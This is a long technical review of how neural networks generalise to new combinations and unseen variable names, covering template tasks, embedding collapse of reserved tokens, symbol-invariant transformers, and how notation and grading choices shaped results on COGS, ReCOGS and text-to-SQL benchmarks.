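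In Geiger and colleagues' hardest task, deciding whether one English-like sentence follows from another, every network failed when intermediate values were missing. Even with those values supplied, standard networks scored only between 47% and 54% with three possible labels. A network designed to process the two sentences jointly, along a shared tree, reached 90%.

So by Geiger and colleagues' standard, Langedijk and colleagues' test is not entirely fair. But this can't fully explain the failure, because the data without "not b" don't determine the rule either, and all four networks still scored at least 98% on that pattern. More likely, the networks treat variables as interchangeable but learn negation separately for each operator. Langedijk and colleagues draw this conclusion for the standard transformer.

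### New combinations of old functions

Holding out combinations can also make a network look better than it is. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of six letters. Some held-out sequences are equivalent to sequences used in training. Sorting the letters of "banana" and then picking the most frequent one gives "a", and so does the reverse order. A network trained on one order may succeed on the other without having learned to combine the two functions.

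To remove such duplicates, the group used random one-to-one substitutions of letters, which almost never combine to give the same result. Transformers trained only on final answers then scored 0% on unseen sequences, even those with just two functions. Adding a function that does nothing reintroduced duplicates and brought the score close to 100%. For example, "do nothing, f, g" and "f, do nothing, g" give the same result, and a random split puts some versions in training and others in the test. Transformers that also learned the intermediate results scored close to 100% with or without these duplicates, as long as the test sequences had the same number of functions as the training sequences. Their accuracy fell as functions appeared in positions that had been rare for them in training.

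Pruthi and colleagues therefore recommend calling a combination unseen only if its overall effect is new. They found that the answer-only transformers succeeded only when the training data included an equivalent combination, and sometimes failed even then. In the logic experiment, for example, the networks failed even though the training data without "not or" contained many formulas of the form ¬A ∧ ¬B, which is equivalent to ¬(A ∨ B).

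Langedijk and colleagues point out that training a large reasoning model seven times, leaving out a different pattern each time, would cost too much. Pruthi and colleagues instead controlled only the last stage of training for Llama 3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, and tested how well it predicted the output of computer programs. Accuracy rose substantially when this stage included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, but barely rose otherwise.

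Changing the form of the training examples can also make a held-out combination learnable. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) used test questions that require combining two facts, each of which had appeared in training only on its own. Accuracy stayed near zero with the original training data. It eventually reached 100% when the data also presented the single facts in the format that the second step requires.

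## Testing with variable names never seen in training

The networks in the last section could negate b without having seen "not b", but b itself was in their training data. A stricter test keeps the structure of the problem but replaces one or more names with names that never occurred in training. Take the fact A, the conditional "if A then B" and the query "B?". Replacing B with U throughout gives a problem with one unseen name, and replacing A with U1 and B with U2 gives a problem with only unseen names. The answer is yes in all three versions.

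A network can only process a token that has an embedding, so the tester has to give each new variable name an embedding. Some researchers reserve tokens in the vocabulary and keep them out of the training data. Others draw a random vector at test time. The two methods can give different results, because training can change the vectors of a reserved token even if the token never appears in the data.

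### Reading, distinguishing and writing a name

An unseen name can cause trouble in several ways. The network has to process a vector that did not appear in training. If a problem contains two unseen names, the network has to tell them apart. If the answer or the reasoning steps contain the name, the network also has to output it, by giving that token a higher score than every familiar token.

A network that has learned the rule may still fail a test because it cannot write the new name. Copying "D" requires the network to read the symbol and write it, without comparing it to anything. To decide whether the two symbols in "CD" are the same, the network must read them and tell them apart, but it only has to answer yes or no.

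### Template tasks

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied these abilities with template tasks. A template is a string with blanks, written here as Greek letters, and the generator fills different blanks with different names. One of their tasks has two templates:

- α = 1; β = −1; print(α), with the answer +1
- α = 1; β = −1; print(β), with the answer −1

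The test uses the same two programs with variable names that never occurred in training. In an even simpler task, the answer is +1 for the template αα and −1 for the template αβ. A network trained on AA, BB, AB and BA should answer +1 for CC and −1 for CD.

The group proved that a plain fully connected network fails on unseen symbols however much training data it gets. A simplified version of such a network measures how similar two strings are by counting the positions where they agree. CC doesn't agree with AA or AB at any position, so the network has no basis for matching it to either template. Attention in a transformer also compares the positions within one string, and these match in CC and differ in CD, whatever the names are.

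For transformers, the group proved an upper limit on the error:

|*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*z*)| ≤ *C*√(log(1/δ)/*n*) + *C*√(1/ρ).

Here *f̂*(*x*) is the network's output for a string *x* with unseen names, *f*(*z*) is the correct answer for its template *z*, and *n* is the number of training examples. *C* is a constant that depends on the task and the network. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−*cn*), where *c* is another constant.

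The last symbol, ρ, measures the variety of names. It is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one name appears in an example of any one template. If two blanks are filled from *m* equally likely names, each name appears in 2/*m* of the examples, so ρ is *m*/2. With only ten names, ρ is 5 even if there are a million examples, so the second term stays large.

The theorem covers a very wide one-layer transformer in which training adjusts only the last layer. In experiments with ordinary two-layer transformers, the error on unseen names also fell as the training set grew. However, the group drew *n* examples from *n* names, so these experiments do not separate the effect of more varied names from the effect of more examples. The transformers also needed a lot of data for such simple tasks.

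Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, attribute the benefit of variety to fewer accidental overlaps. Two training programs that happen to share a variable name look more alike than their templates are. If each program uses two of *m* names, two programs share at least one with probability (4*m* − 6)/(*m*(*m* − 1)), which is 38% for ten names and 0.4% for a thousand. The arrangement of the overlaps also matters. Networks trained on two datasets that use every name equally often can still differ in how well they handle new names, for example because the overlaps in one dataset cluster around a few examples.

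Varying what the names mean can have a similar benefit. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on algebra problems in which the same token stood for different elements in different sequences. The transformers reached almost perfect accuracy and also handled algebraic structures they had not been trained on, though the tokens had appeared in training.

### Why copying is harder than classifying

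In the simplest copying task, the template and the answer are both α. A network trained to answer A with A, B with B and C with C should answer D with D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a network with one attention layer makes almost no progress on D at the start of training if its embeddings have many dimensions.

When the network learns to copy A, its weights change so that an input in the direction of A's embedding produces an output in the same direction. The embedding of D is random, and random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so the changes for A, B and C hardly affect D. Adding dimensions brings the vectors closer to perpendicular, so larger networks do worse on this task.

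The remedy is to add one trainable number, *b*, to each attention head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer). A head normally multiplies its input vectors by a matrix of weights before passing them on. The modified head also passes on *b* times the original vectors. The same *b* applies to every token, so raising it to copy A also helps the head copy D.

A second number, *a*, makes it easier for a head to detect that two positions hold the same token. With it, transformers needed about a tenth of the data on several template tasks. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also added both numbers to each head of GPT-2, an early language model, which meant 288 new parameters on top of 117 million. Its perplexity on a large set of Wikipedia articles fell from 16.83 to 16.40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

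### Logic problems with unseen names

Yes-or-no logic problems seem to avoid the difficulty of copying names unless the network writes out its steps. When it writes out forward chaining, it copies each conditional it uses and lists the known facts again, so every step contains names. Writing out the steps helped a lot on SimpleLogic, but it also means the network can fail by miscopying a name.

Lazić and colleagues tested this with problems of 5 to 20 statements and up to 40 conditionals. Each statement had a one-token name drawn from a list of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 names. The vocabulary also contained 100 reserved tokens that never occurred in training. The group trained ten-layer transformers on a constant supply of new problems and tested them on 2,048 problems in three versions: with familiar names only, with an unseen name for the query, and with unseen names throughout.

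The written steps show how the standard transformers, which did well with familiar names, failed when the queried name was the only one not seen in training. In one problem, "enchanting" was a fact and a conditional led from it to the unseen name. The transformer miscopied the conditional as "if enchanting then perfect", continued from there and answered no. In another, the unseen name was one of the facts, but the transformer left it out when listing them.

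Most of the errors were of this kind, with the transformer answering "no" when the correct answer was "yes". Half the queries were provable, so a network that always answered "no" would still score about 50%. The final score alone would not show that the transformer had made mistakes while copying. In the "enchanting" example, it performed the forward-chaining step correctly on a conditional it had copied incorrectly.

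### How unused names become alike

At every position, training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of the others. A reserved token is never correct, so the network learns not to output it. Lazić and colleagues found that training also makes the unembeddings of these tokens almost identical. Their transformers use the same vectors as embeddings, so the network has trouble distinguishing two unseen names in both its input and its output.

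Part of the explanation is a lemma about two tokens, *i* and *j*, that are never the correct answer in training:

‖*W*ⱼ(*t*+1) − *W*ᵢ(*t*+1)‖ ≤ (1 − λη + η*r*²*p*) · ‖*W*ⱼ(*t*) − *W*ᵢ(*t*)‖.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *W*ᵢ(*t*) and *W*ⱼ(*t*) are the unembeddings of the two tokens after *t* training steps, and the double bars give the length of a vector, so each side contains the distance between the two unembeddings.
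- η is the learning rate, or step size, at step *t*.
- λ is the strength of weight decay, a part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.
- *r* is the greatest length that the network's last internal vector can have.
- *p* is the highest probability that the network gives to either token on any training example at step *t*.

In a gradient descent step, weight decay multiplies a reserved token's unembedding by 1 − λη, and the rest of the step moves it away from the network's last internal vectors in proportion to the probability the token received. Subtracting one reserved token's update from the other's gives the lemma. The term with *p* accounts for any difference between the two tokens' probabilities, which can push their unembeddings apart.

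Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, the weight decay is 0.1 and *p* is negligible. Each step then multiplies the distance by at most 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. After 1,000 steps, at most 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the distance remains. After 5,000 steps, less than 1% remains.

The lemma guarantees that the distance shrinks whenever *r*²*p* is less than λ. This can require *p* to be very small. Many transformers rescale their last internal vector to a standard length, about 32 for a vector with 1,024 entries. Then *r*² is about 1,000, and *p* has to be below about 0.0001. A network that fits its training data well can meet this condition, because it gives almost no probability to tokens that never occur.

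Two names can remain easy to tell apart even as the distance between their vectors shrinks. Halving the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) halves the distance between them but leaves them perpendicular. The other part of the update can change their directions. Early in training, all reserved tokens receive similar small probabilities, so each step pushes their vectors in nearly the same direction. If the two halved vectors both move by (−1, −1), they become (−0.5, −1) and (−1, −0.5). Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors with the same direction, rises from 0 to 0.8.

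Lazić and colleagues measured this similarity in transformers trained with AdamW rather than the plain gradient descent in the lemma. The reserved tokens became much more alike than the familiar ones, especially when the network rescaled its last internal vector. Stronger weight decay made the effect worse, but it also occurred without weight decay, where the lemma does not guarantee any shrinking.

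### Comparing the remedies

Lazić and colleagues adapted the copying remedy of Boix-Adserà and colleagues into what they call copy attention. Separate attention heads attend to an earlier token and add its original embedding to the network's last internal vector, which raises that token's score. They combined this with three ways of preventing the collapse: they froze all embeddings at their random starting values, replaced them with new random vectors every 100 steps, or stopped replacing them after the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps.

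| Embeddings | Standard transformer | Transformer with copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails with one or more unseen names | Handles one unseen name after training on 9,600 names, but fails if all names are unseen |
| Frozen | Handles unseen names, but less accurately or only with more training names | Handles unseen names |
| Reset throughout training | Handles unseen names if there are enough training names | Handles unseen names |
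| Reset only at first | Fails once the resets stop | Handles unseen names, except after training on only 150 names |

When embeddings are trained normally, copy attention and more varied training names enable a model to write one new name, but not to tell several new names apart. Early in training, transformers with copy attention could copy an unseen name whether they were trained on 600, 2,400 or 9,600 names, but only the one trained on 9,600 kept this ability, so the test result depends on when training stops.

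The last row of the table shows that collapse does not always cause failure. After the resets stopped, the similarity between reserved tokens rose to about 0.9, but copy attention was precise enough to pick out the correct token. Freezing or resetting only the vectors of names worked worse than freezing or resetting all the vectors, which remains unexplained.

Earlier work on language models introduced the idea of resetting embeddings, and Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) extended it to unseen tokens in *Dual Process Learning*. They replaced the noun and adjective in sentences such as "the dog is happy" with random vectors and checked whether the internal vectors of BERT models still showed which was which. The models passed this test early in training but performed at chance by the end. The random vectors were new and could not have collapsed during training, so the collapse of reserved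 tokens is only one reason why networks fail with new names. Anand and colleagues attribute the decline to the network storing more information about each word in its embedding and relying less on the rest of the sentence.

Resets prevent this but also erase what the embeddings have learned. On an artificial task with nouns and adjectives, stopping the resets after a while let the network memorise common words and still handle new ones. On the logic problems, temporary resets worked only with copy attention. Anand and colleagues also tried a milder method on GPT-2. During 2,000 steps of further training, they replaced about 10% of the tokens in each step with random vectors and restored the original embeddings afterwards. GPT-2's accuracy on simple syllogisms with an unseen term rose substantially, while ordinary further training left it low.

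When Lazić and colleagues trained small language models on web text, freezing the embeddings made the models' predictions considerably worse, while copy attention made them slightly better. Most tokens in ordinary text have meanings that a model benefits from storing, unlike arbitrary names.

A new name can also be a new combination of familiar tokens, such as "qwert" for a network that reads single letters. Such names don't cause the collapse, because every token has occurred in training. Transformers trained on names of up to *n* letters handled new names of the same lengths but did worse on names one letter longer. They often cut these names short, and with longer names they also confused names that began with the same letters.

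### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models from Google, has 99 tokens that its developers left unused so that others could give them a meaning later. Lazić and colleagues compared the embeddings of these tokens with those of 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens. The table gives the average cosine similarity in the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model size (parameters) | Unused tokens | Ordinary tokens |
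|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Unused tokens are more alike than ordinary ones in every model. The effect is severe only in the smallest model and does not decline further between 12 and 27 billion parameters. Larger models also have longer embeddings, so the table does not show whether model size or embedding length matters.

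The group then trained the smallest model further on logic problems, using 80 names of one kind at a time. It reached about 90% accuracy within 500 steps when the names were English adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 steps when they were unused tokens. The collapse may be the reason, but so may the model's earlier training, which included many adjectives and letters but none of the unused tokens. Giving the unused tokens new random vectors before the extra training would help separate the two explanations.

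### Networks that ignore names by design

Training on varied names only encourages a network to treat them alike, but some architectures build this in. In the design of Işık and colleagues, the embedding of each variable name combines a learned part, which is the same for all names and marks the token as a variable, with a random part that distinguishes the name from the rest. The program draws new random parts at every training step to stop the network from memorising them. After training, the program can create more names in the same way. The network uses the same embeddings to produce its output, so it can also write the new names.

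They tested this on formulas about events over time, where the network has to write a sequence of events that makes the formula true. In one experiment, they renamed the variables in the training data so that the names always first appeared in the same order in the answer. This left the problems logically unchanged, but a standard transformer trained on them scored only 34.1% on the ordinary test set, versus 98.2% after training on the original data. A model with the two-part embeddings scored 95.9% after training on the renamed data. A standard transformer scored slightly higher, at 98.0%, when they randomly renamed the variables in its training data at every step, so the two-part embeddings were not necessary here.

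Two-part embeddings had an advantage when the number of names grew. After training on formulas with at most five names, the network that used them solved 90.8% of a test set with up to ten names and longer formulas, and 77.7% of a similar set in propositional logic. It beat random renaming on both. The design made training 13% slower, and the user has to list the interchangeable tokens by hand and train the network from scratch.

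Random vectors can still affect the answer. To measure this, Işık and colleagues introduced alpha-covariance. The tester gives the network several renamed versions of a problem, changes the names in its answers back and counts the different answers. With *P* versions and *U* different answers, the measure is

1 − (*U* − 1)/(*P* − 1).

If six versions lead to three different answers, the value is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A value of 1 means renaming never changed the answer, and 0 means every version led to a different one.

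The symbol-invariant transformer of Işık and Li guarantees a value of 1. It makes one copy of the problem for each variable name and processes every copy with the same weights. For "not (a or b)", a's copy is "not (this or other)" and b's copy is "not (other or this)". To exchange information, the network averages the copies' vectors at each position, except at a variable's position, where it uses the vector from that variable's copy. When the network generates output, each name's score comes from that name's copy, and every other token's score is an average over the copies. Renaming the variables only reorders the copies, which doesn't affect the averages, so the answer changes only in its names.

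After training on propositional formulas with at most five variable names, this network solved 95.1% of the test set with up to ten, while the two-part embeddings solved 77.7%. On the formulas about time, the two designs scored about the same. Işık and Li suggest that the main difficulty is the relations between variables in propositional logic, and reasoning about time in the formulas about time.

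The copies take time and memory. Computation in the attention layers grows with the number of names multiplied by the square of the problem's length. With ten names, the average time per propositional problem rose from 3.38 to 5.13 milliseconds. On the formulas about time, going from five names to ten increased memory use from 1.9 to 3.9 gigabytes. Programs with hundreds of variables would take too much time and memory to be practical. The network also cannot output a name that is absent from the problem, because such a name has no copy. Işık and Li could convert an ordinary trained transformer with a little further training, but only into a simpler version that combines the copies at the output. This version scored about 71% on the propositional test set.

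A model can have a perfect alpha-covariance and still give wrong answers. Trained on a tenth of the usual data, the symbol-invariant transformer had an alpha-covariance of 1 but solved only 70.4% of ordinary propositional problems. Such a network would pass a renaming test even before training, so the test reveals nothing new about it. Conversely, GPT-5.2, a large language model, solved 99.7% of the propositional problems, although its alpha-covariance was 0.01 on those with five names. Many formulas have several correct answers, so a model can give a different one after each renaming and still be right.

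Other designs apply the same idea to other kinds of symbol. In *Renamer*, Ankner, Renda and Carbin built a transformer that processes program code and is unaffected by variable names. Its error in simulating a processor was 25% to 53% lower than a standard transformer's. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) gave all the digits in Sudoku the same embedding and let the network compare symbols as well as positions. After training only on 9 × 9 puzzles, the network could handle 16 × 16 and 25 × 25 puzzles, which contain symbols it had never seen.

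Treating every token as an arbitrary name is too extreme for most purposes. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, trained a language model that receives a new random vector for each character in every text. The model must work out from context which character is which, as in solving a substitution cipher. After 511 characters its perplexity was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for a standard model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed much more slowly. The designs for logic and code avoid most of this loss in performance by treating only variable names as interchangeable. Another approach changes the output notation so that the answer contains no names, for example by numbering variables by their word position. Most renaming tests on pretrained language models use familiar words or letters as the new names, which avoids the problems specific to unused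 tokens.

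## Choosing the output notation and the grading

Most symbolic answers have several equivalent written forms. For example, x + 1 and 1 + x denote the same function, and renaming the bound variables in a logical formula doesn't change its meaning. The designer of a test has to choose which form the network should write and whether to accept the others. Both choices affect the score, and in COGS, a dataset of English sentences and logical formulas, they affected it enough to change what the results seemed to show.

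### COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, asked networks to translate English sentences into formulas. For "Emma ate the cake on the table", the correct answer is

`*cake(x_3); *table(x_6); eat.agent(x_1, Emma) AND eat.theme(x_1, x_3) AND cake.nmod.on(x_3, x_6)`

Each variable's number is the position of a word in the sentence, counting from zero. "Ate" is word 1, so `x_1` stands for the act of eating. "Cake" is word 3 and "table" is word 6. The asterisk means "the". Emma is the agent (the one eating), and the cake is the theme (the thing eaten). The last part places the cake on the table, and `nmod` marks a noun modifier.

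Numbering variables by position avoids arbitrary names and lets a network work out a new variable's name from the sentence. The parts joined by AND also have a fixed order, so each sentence has exactly one accepted formula. Kim and Linzen graded by exact match, counting an answer as correct only if it was the same string as the reference answer. A formula missing only its last bracket is therefore marked wrong.

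The training set has 24,155 examples, and the main test covers 21 kinds of generalisation with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen of them put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it did not appear in training. For example, the name "Paula" appears only on its own in training, but is the object of a sentence in the test. The other three kinds require new structures.

| Kind | Training | Test |
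|---|---|---|
| Modified subject | "Noah ate the cake on the plate" | "The cake on the table burned" |
| Nested clauses | Up to two levels, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced" | 3 to 12 levels |
| Nested phrases | Up to two levels, as in "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table" | 3 to 12 levels |

Transformers averaged 96% on new sentences of the familiar kinds, 35% on the generalisation test and 0% on each of the three new structures.

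Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, argued that incidental features of the notation caused much of this failure. They trained small transformers and LSTMs from scratch, with 20 runs per setting. Their transformer scored 81.3% overall even with the original notation. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber had already reached about the same score by changing the position encoding and training for longer, so the 35% partly reflects how Kim and Linzen trained their networks. But Wu and colleagues' transformer still scored only between 0% and 8.4% on the three new structures.

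### A prefix without information

A network writes each COGS variable as the three tokens `x`, `_` and the number. The first two are the same for every variable, so removing them loses no information. This change alone raised the transformer's score from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences with names like "Paula" as the object.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the `x` prefix had biased the network's predictions. In the training data, `x` follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most frequent name, follows one only 4,279 times. A network that has learned these frequencies tends to write `x` after a comma even where a name belongs. Without the prefix, many different numbers appear in the positions that `x` alone had filled.

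A shorter notation did not always raise the score. When the group removed the brackets as well as the prefix, the transformer scored 71.2%, lower than with only the prefix removed but still higher than with the original notation. Removing only the prefix lowered the LSTM's score on these sentences from 21.9% to 18.1%, though its runs varied so much that the drop may be due to chance.

### Longer strings without deeper nesting

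In COGS, deeper nesting makes a sentence longer, and a longer sentence needs higher variable numbers. If the highest number in the training data is 47, the network has never learned to use 48. This is the same problem as unseen names, although nobody set out to test it here. Transformers that learn a separate embedding for each position have the same problem with positions they never saw in training.

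To separate length from depth, Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered their variables. Joining "Emma slept" and "the cat ran" gives a longer string with higher numbers but no nesting. With up to 3,072 such examples in the training data, both networks scored far above the best earlier results in the group's comparison, which were 25% for nested clauses and 35% for nested phrases.

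This change made the strings longer and the numbers higher, so it does not show which of the two mattered. The errors Kim and Linzen had analysed suggest that it was mainly length. Only 0.5% of the wrong answers on deeper nesting had the correct structure with wrong numbers, while 90.3% ended too early.

Length is not the whole explanation either. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extended COGS with training sentences that have up to two levels of nesting or exactly four, and included three levels in the test. Three levels are new to the network, but it has seen longer sentences with four. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) lists scores for a transformer trained from scratch, which solved 98.7% of the sentences with three nested phrases and 55.2% of those with three nested clauses. It solved none with three levels of centre embedding, where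 each clause interrupts another, as in "the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased". Neither length nor unseen numbers can easily account for that failure.

### Moving the phrase

The modified subjects were the hardest part of COGS, and every earlier model in the comparison had scored zero on them. In training, phrases like "on the table" always came after the verb. Their variables therefore had high numbers, and their part of the formula came after the verb's part. "The dog on the chair slept" requires the opposite:

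`*dog(x_1); *chair(x_4); dog.nmod.on(x_1, x_4) AND sleep.agent(x_5, x_1)`

The part of this formula after its last semicolon begins with the modifier. Wu and colleagues examined the answers of networks trained on the original data and found none that began this way.

They then altered some of the training sentences so that modifiers also occurred with low numbers. One method, preposing, moves a modified object to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended". Another inserts "um" at various points, which shifts the positions of the words after it. The last adds a new kind of modifier, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". The table gives the percentage accuracy on modified subjects.

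| Training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Preposing | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| Preposing and "um" | 8.7 | 20.5 |
| Modifiers like "painting the spaceship", with a new label | 54.9 | 24.7 |
| The same modifiers, labelled `nmod` | 88.7 | 82.7 |

Preposing affected only 5% of the training sentences with such phrases and added no modified subjects, so the transformer's rise from zero to 18.6% is good evidence that the numbering had contributed to its failures. The transformer still failed on more than four fifths of the sentences.

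Besides changing the numbering, the strongest variant adds the new modifiers to 15% of the training examples, on subjects as well as objects, and gives them the label already used for phrases like "on the table". A network trained on this data has therefore been trained to output `nmod` for modified subjects. It still has to transfer what it learned from "painting the spaceship" to "on the table", but that is a smaller step than the original test required. Wu and colleagues conclude that the variable numbering was mostly responsible for the zeros. The preposing result supports a weaker conclusion, that the numbering caused some of the failure.

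### When position numbers help

The group used these findings to build a revised dataset, also called ReCOGS. It drops the prefix and includes the joined examples, the preposed objects and the "um"s, but not the new modifiers. It also replaces the position numbers with random ones, which stay consistent within a formula. "A zebra needed to walk" might become

`zebra(12); need(31) AND agent(31, 12) AND xcomp(31, 7) AND walk(7) AND agent(7, 12)`

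where `xcomp` connects the needing to the walking. Each sentence appears in training with five different sets of numbers.

The transformer scored lower with random numbers than with position numbers, which suggests that position numbers were not only an obstacle. It averaged 4.5% on modified subjects in ReCOGS, which uses random numbers. In *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, Bruns (2025) retrained the same kind of transformer on a version that keeps the position numbers, and it scored 19.7%.

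A network can name a variable by copying the position of its word if variables are numbered by position, but if the numbers are random, it has to keep track of which number it gave to the zebra and reuse it when stating who walks. The original notation had therefore made one part of the task artificially hard and another artificially easy.

Removing the variables altogether makes the task easier still, but loses some of the meaning. Qiu and colleagues' variable-free version of COGS writes the zebra sentence as `need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`. Wu and colleagues point out that this formula means that a zebra needs a zebra to walk, and the two zebras may be different animals. Models scored much higher on this version, partly because they did not have to make a distinction that the original notation requires.

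### Grading by meaning

Exact-match grading cannot work when variables are numbered at random, because nothing in the sentence determines whether the zebra should be 47 or 12. Wu and colleagues therefore used meaning-based grading, which accepts any answer equivalent to the reference. In their version, an answer is equivalent if renaming its variables one-to-one produces the reference, regardless of the order of the parts.

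Suppose the reference is `table(1) AND sturdy(1)`, which describes a sturdy table. The answer `table(46) AND sturdy(46)` is correct, because changing 46 to 1 gives the reference. The answer `table(46) AND sturdy(7)` is wrong, because matching the reference would require changing both 46 and 7 to 1, which is not a one-to-one renaming. This answer describes a table and something sturdy, which need not be the table.

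Comparing names and order is enough for COGS because its formulas only join simple statements with AND. In a richer notation, equivalent formulas can differ in other ways, as ¬(a ∨ b) and ¬a ∧ ¬b do, so a grader has to test logical equivalence. The same problem comes up with formal specifications that language models write.

The same answers from the same network can score very differently depending on how they are graded. *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (Lindemann, Koller and Titov, 2023) presents a network that first predicts which output tokens each word contributes and then orders them. The table gives its accuracy on COGS, in percent.

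| Kind | Exact match | Order of parts ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Modified subject | 9 | 33 |
| Nested clauses | 79 | 82 |
| Nested phrases | 85 | 91 |

Results on modified subjects varied widely between runs, but on average exact match rejected most of the correct answers, probably because these sentences require the parts in an order that never occurs in training. The grading made little difference on nested clauses and phrases, where the order is familiar from training.

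### Was the test fair?

A learner that has seen phrases like "on the table" only after objects could reasonably conclude that they can appear only there. Wu and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Many languages treat subjects and objects differently, and learners presumably discover this partly from what they never hear. By the standard of Geiger and colleagues, the training data do not single out the intended rule.

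Kim and Linzen had made a similar concession. In a collection of speech addressed to children, they found 13 declarative sentences with such a phrase on the subject and more than 100 with one on the object. The collection also contained many fragments like "a disk from a game". Children therefore get some evidence that is missing from COGS, and nobody had tested whether people would generalise without it.

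Li and colleagues responded by adding 100 fragments like "the cat on the table" to the training data of SLOG. These fragments show that a modified noun can stand on its own and give the modifier low position numbers. The transformer trained from scratch still scored 0% on modified subjects, even when the grading ignored variable names and the order of the parts. T5 and LLaMA, two language models already trained on large amounts of text, scored 0.8% and 28.9%. They had almost certainly read many English sentences with modified subjects, so unfamiliarity with such sentences cannot explain their errors. They may still have lacked evidence about how to write the formulas.

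The other objection came from a reviewer of the ReCOGS paper, who worried that researchers would keep adjusting the notation until the scores went up. Wu and colleagues accept the risk but consider such experiments useful as long as the new formulas have the same truth conditions as the old ones. Removing the prefix meets this condition. But the condition does not cover the training sentences, and adding modified subjects can make the test easier without changing the meaning of any existing formula. A higher score after reformatting is therefore easiest to interpret if the sentences stay the same and the researchers report the results for every notation they tried.

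### A solution written by hand

Bruns tested whether the failure lay in the architecture or in training by writing a solution in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The program matches each sentence against 19 patterns of word types, such as noun-verb-noun, to find out who did what. One further rule skips nouns inside phrases like "on the table" when looking for the participants.

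On ReCOGS with position numbers, this program solved every test sentence of the familiar kinds. It also scored 100% on every kind of generalisation except modified subjects, where it scored 92.2%. The trained transformer scored 40% on nested phrases and 52% on nested clauses. As with BERT on the logic problems, a transformer can represent a good solution that it does not learn in training.

The program also suggested what the trained network might be doing. Without the rule that skips nouns, the program would take the noun nearest to the verb as the subject, so in "The cat on the mat ran" it would choose the mat instead of the cat. Bruns looked for this mistake in the answers of ten trained transformers. He considered only sentences with one verb and the agent before it, and only answers with a single wrong part. Of 767 such answers, 765 had the wrong agent, and 740 of these gave the noun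 nearest to the verb.

Answers with several mistakes are common and remain unexplained. The mistakes Bruns examined fit a shortcut in which the network takes the noun just before the verb as the one who acts, which works as long as subjects have no modifiers. This explanation also correctly predicted a new weakness with phrases that separate the two nouns after a verb, as in "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish", where accuracy was only 13%. Adding one or two layers to the network did not improve its score on modified subjects.

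### Splitting database questions

The output notation also affects which examples count as the same when researchers split a dataset into training and test sets. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* for translating English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

The usual method, a question split, puts each pair of question and query in either the training set or the test set. But "What states border Texas?" and "What states border Massachusetts?" have the same query apart from the name, and people can phrase either question in many ways. The training set may therefore contain nearly every test query. The group's alternative, a query split, replaces names and numbers in the queries with placeholders and puts all questions with the same resulting query in the same set.

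To measure the difference, they built a baseline that uses a query from the training data as a template and fills in names from the question, so it cannot produce a query with a new structure. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of a recurrent network that can copy words from the question.

| Dataset | Baseline, question split | Network, question split | Baseline, query split | Network, query split |
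|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 80 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| ATIS (flights) | 46 | 51 | 0 | 32 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 57 | 71 | 0 | 20 |
| Restaurants | 95 | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| Scholar (publications) | 52 | 59 | 0 | 5 |

On the question split of Advising, the baseline beat every network the group tried. That dataset has 4,570 questions but only 211 different queries, or about 22 questions per query. The baseline fails completely on the query split, and the network's results there show that it had also relied heavily on familiar queries, though it could write some new ones on ATIS and GeoQuery. The question split is still useful for measuring how well a system handles different wordings of the same request.

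Even a query split leaves some structures in both the training and test sets. "Which rivers run through Florida?" and "Which cities are in Alabama?" produce queries with different tables and columns but the same form. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) therefore replaces the names of tables and columns as well before splitting the data.

When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated the comparison with logical formulas in place of SQL, the type of split had little effect. The formulas stay closer to the English wording, so "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" share one SQL query but have two formulas. The group thinks that this notation makes networks more likely to learn how to combine parts. The split may also be a weaker test, because two questions with the same meaning can end up with one in the training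 set and the other in the test set.

Some researchers replace each name in a question with a placeholder for its type, such as a city or a course, which can also make a system look better. On Advising, this raised the score of a network without the copying mechanism from 29% to 88% on the question split, but the score stayed at 0% on the query split. Recognising the names is part of the real task, so Finegan-Dollak and colleagues recommend also reporting results without placeholders.

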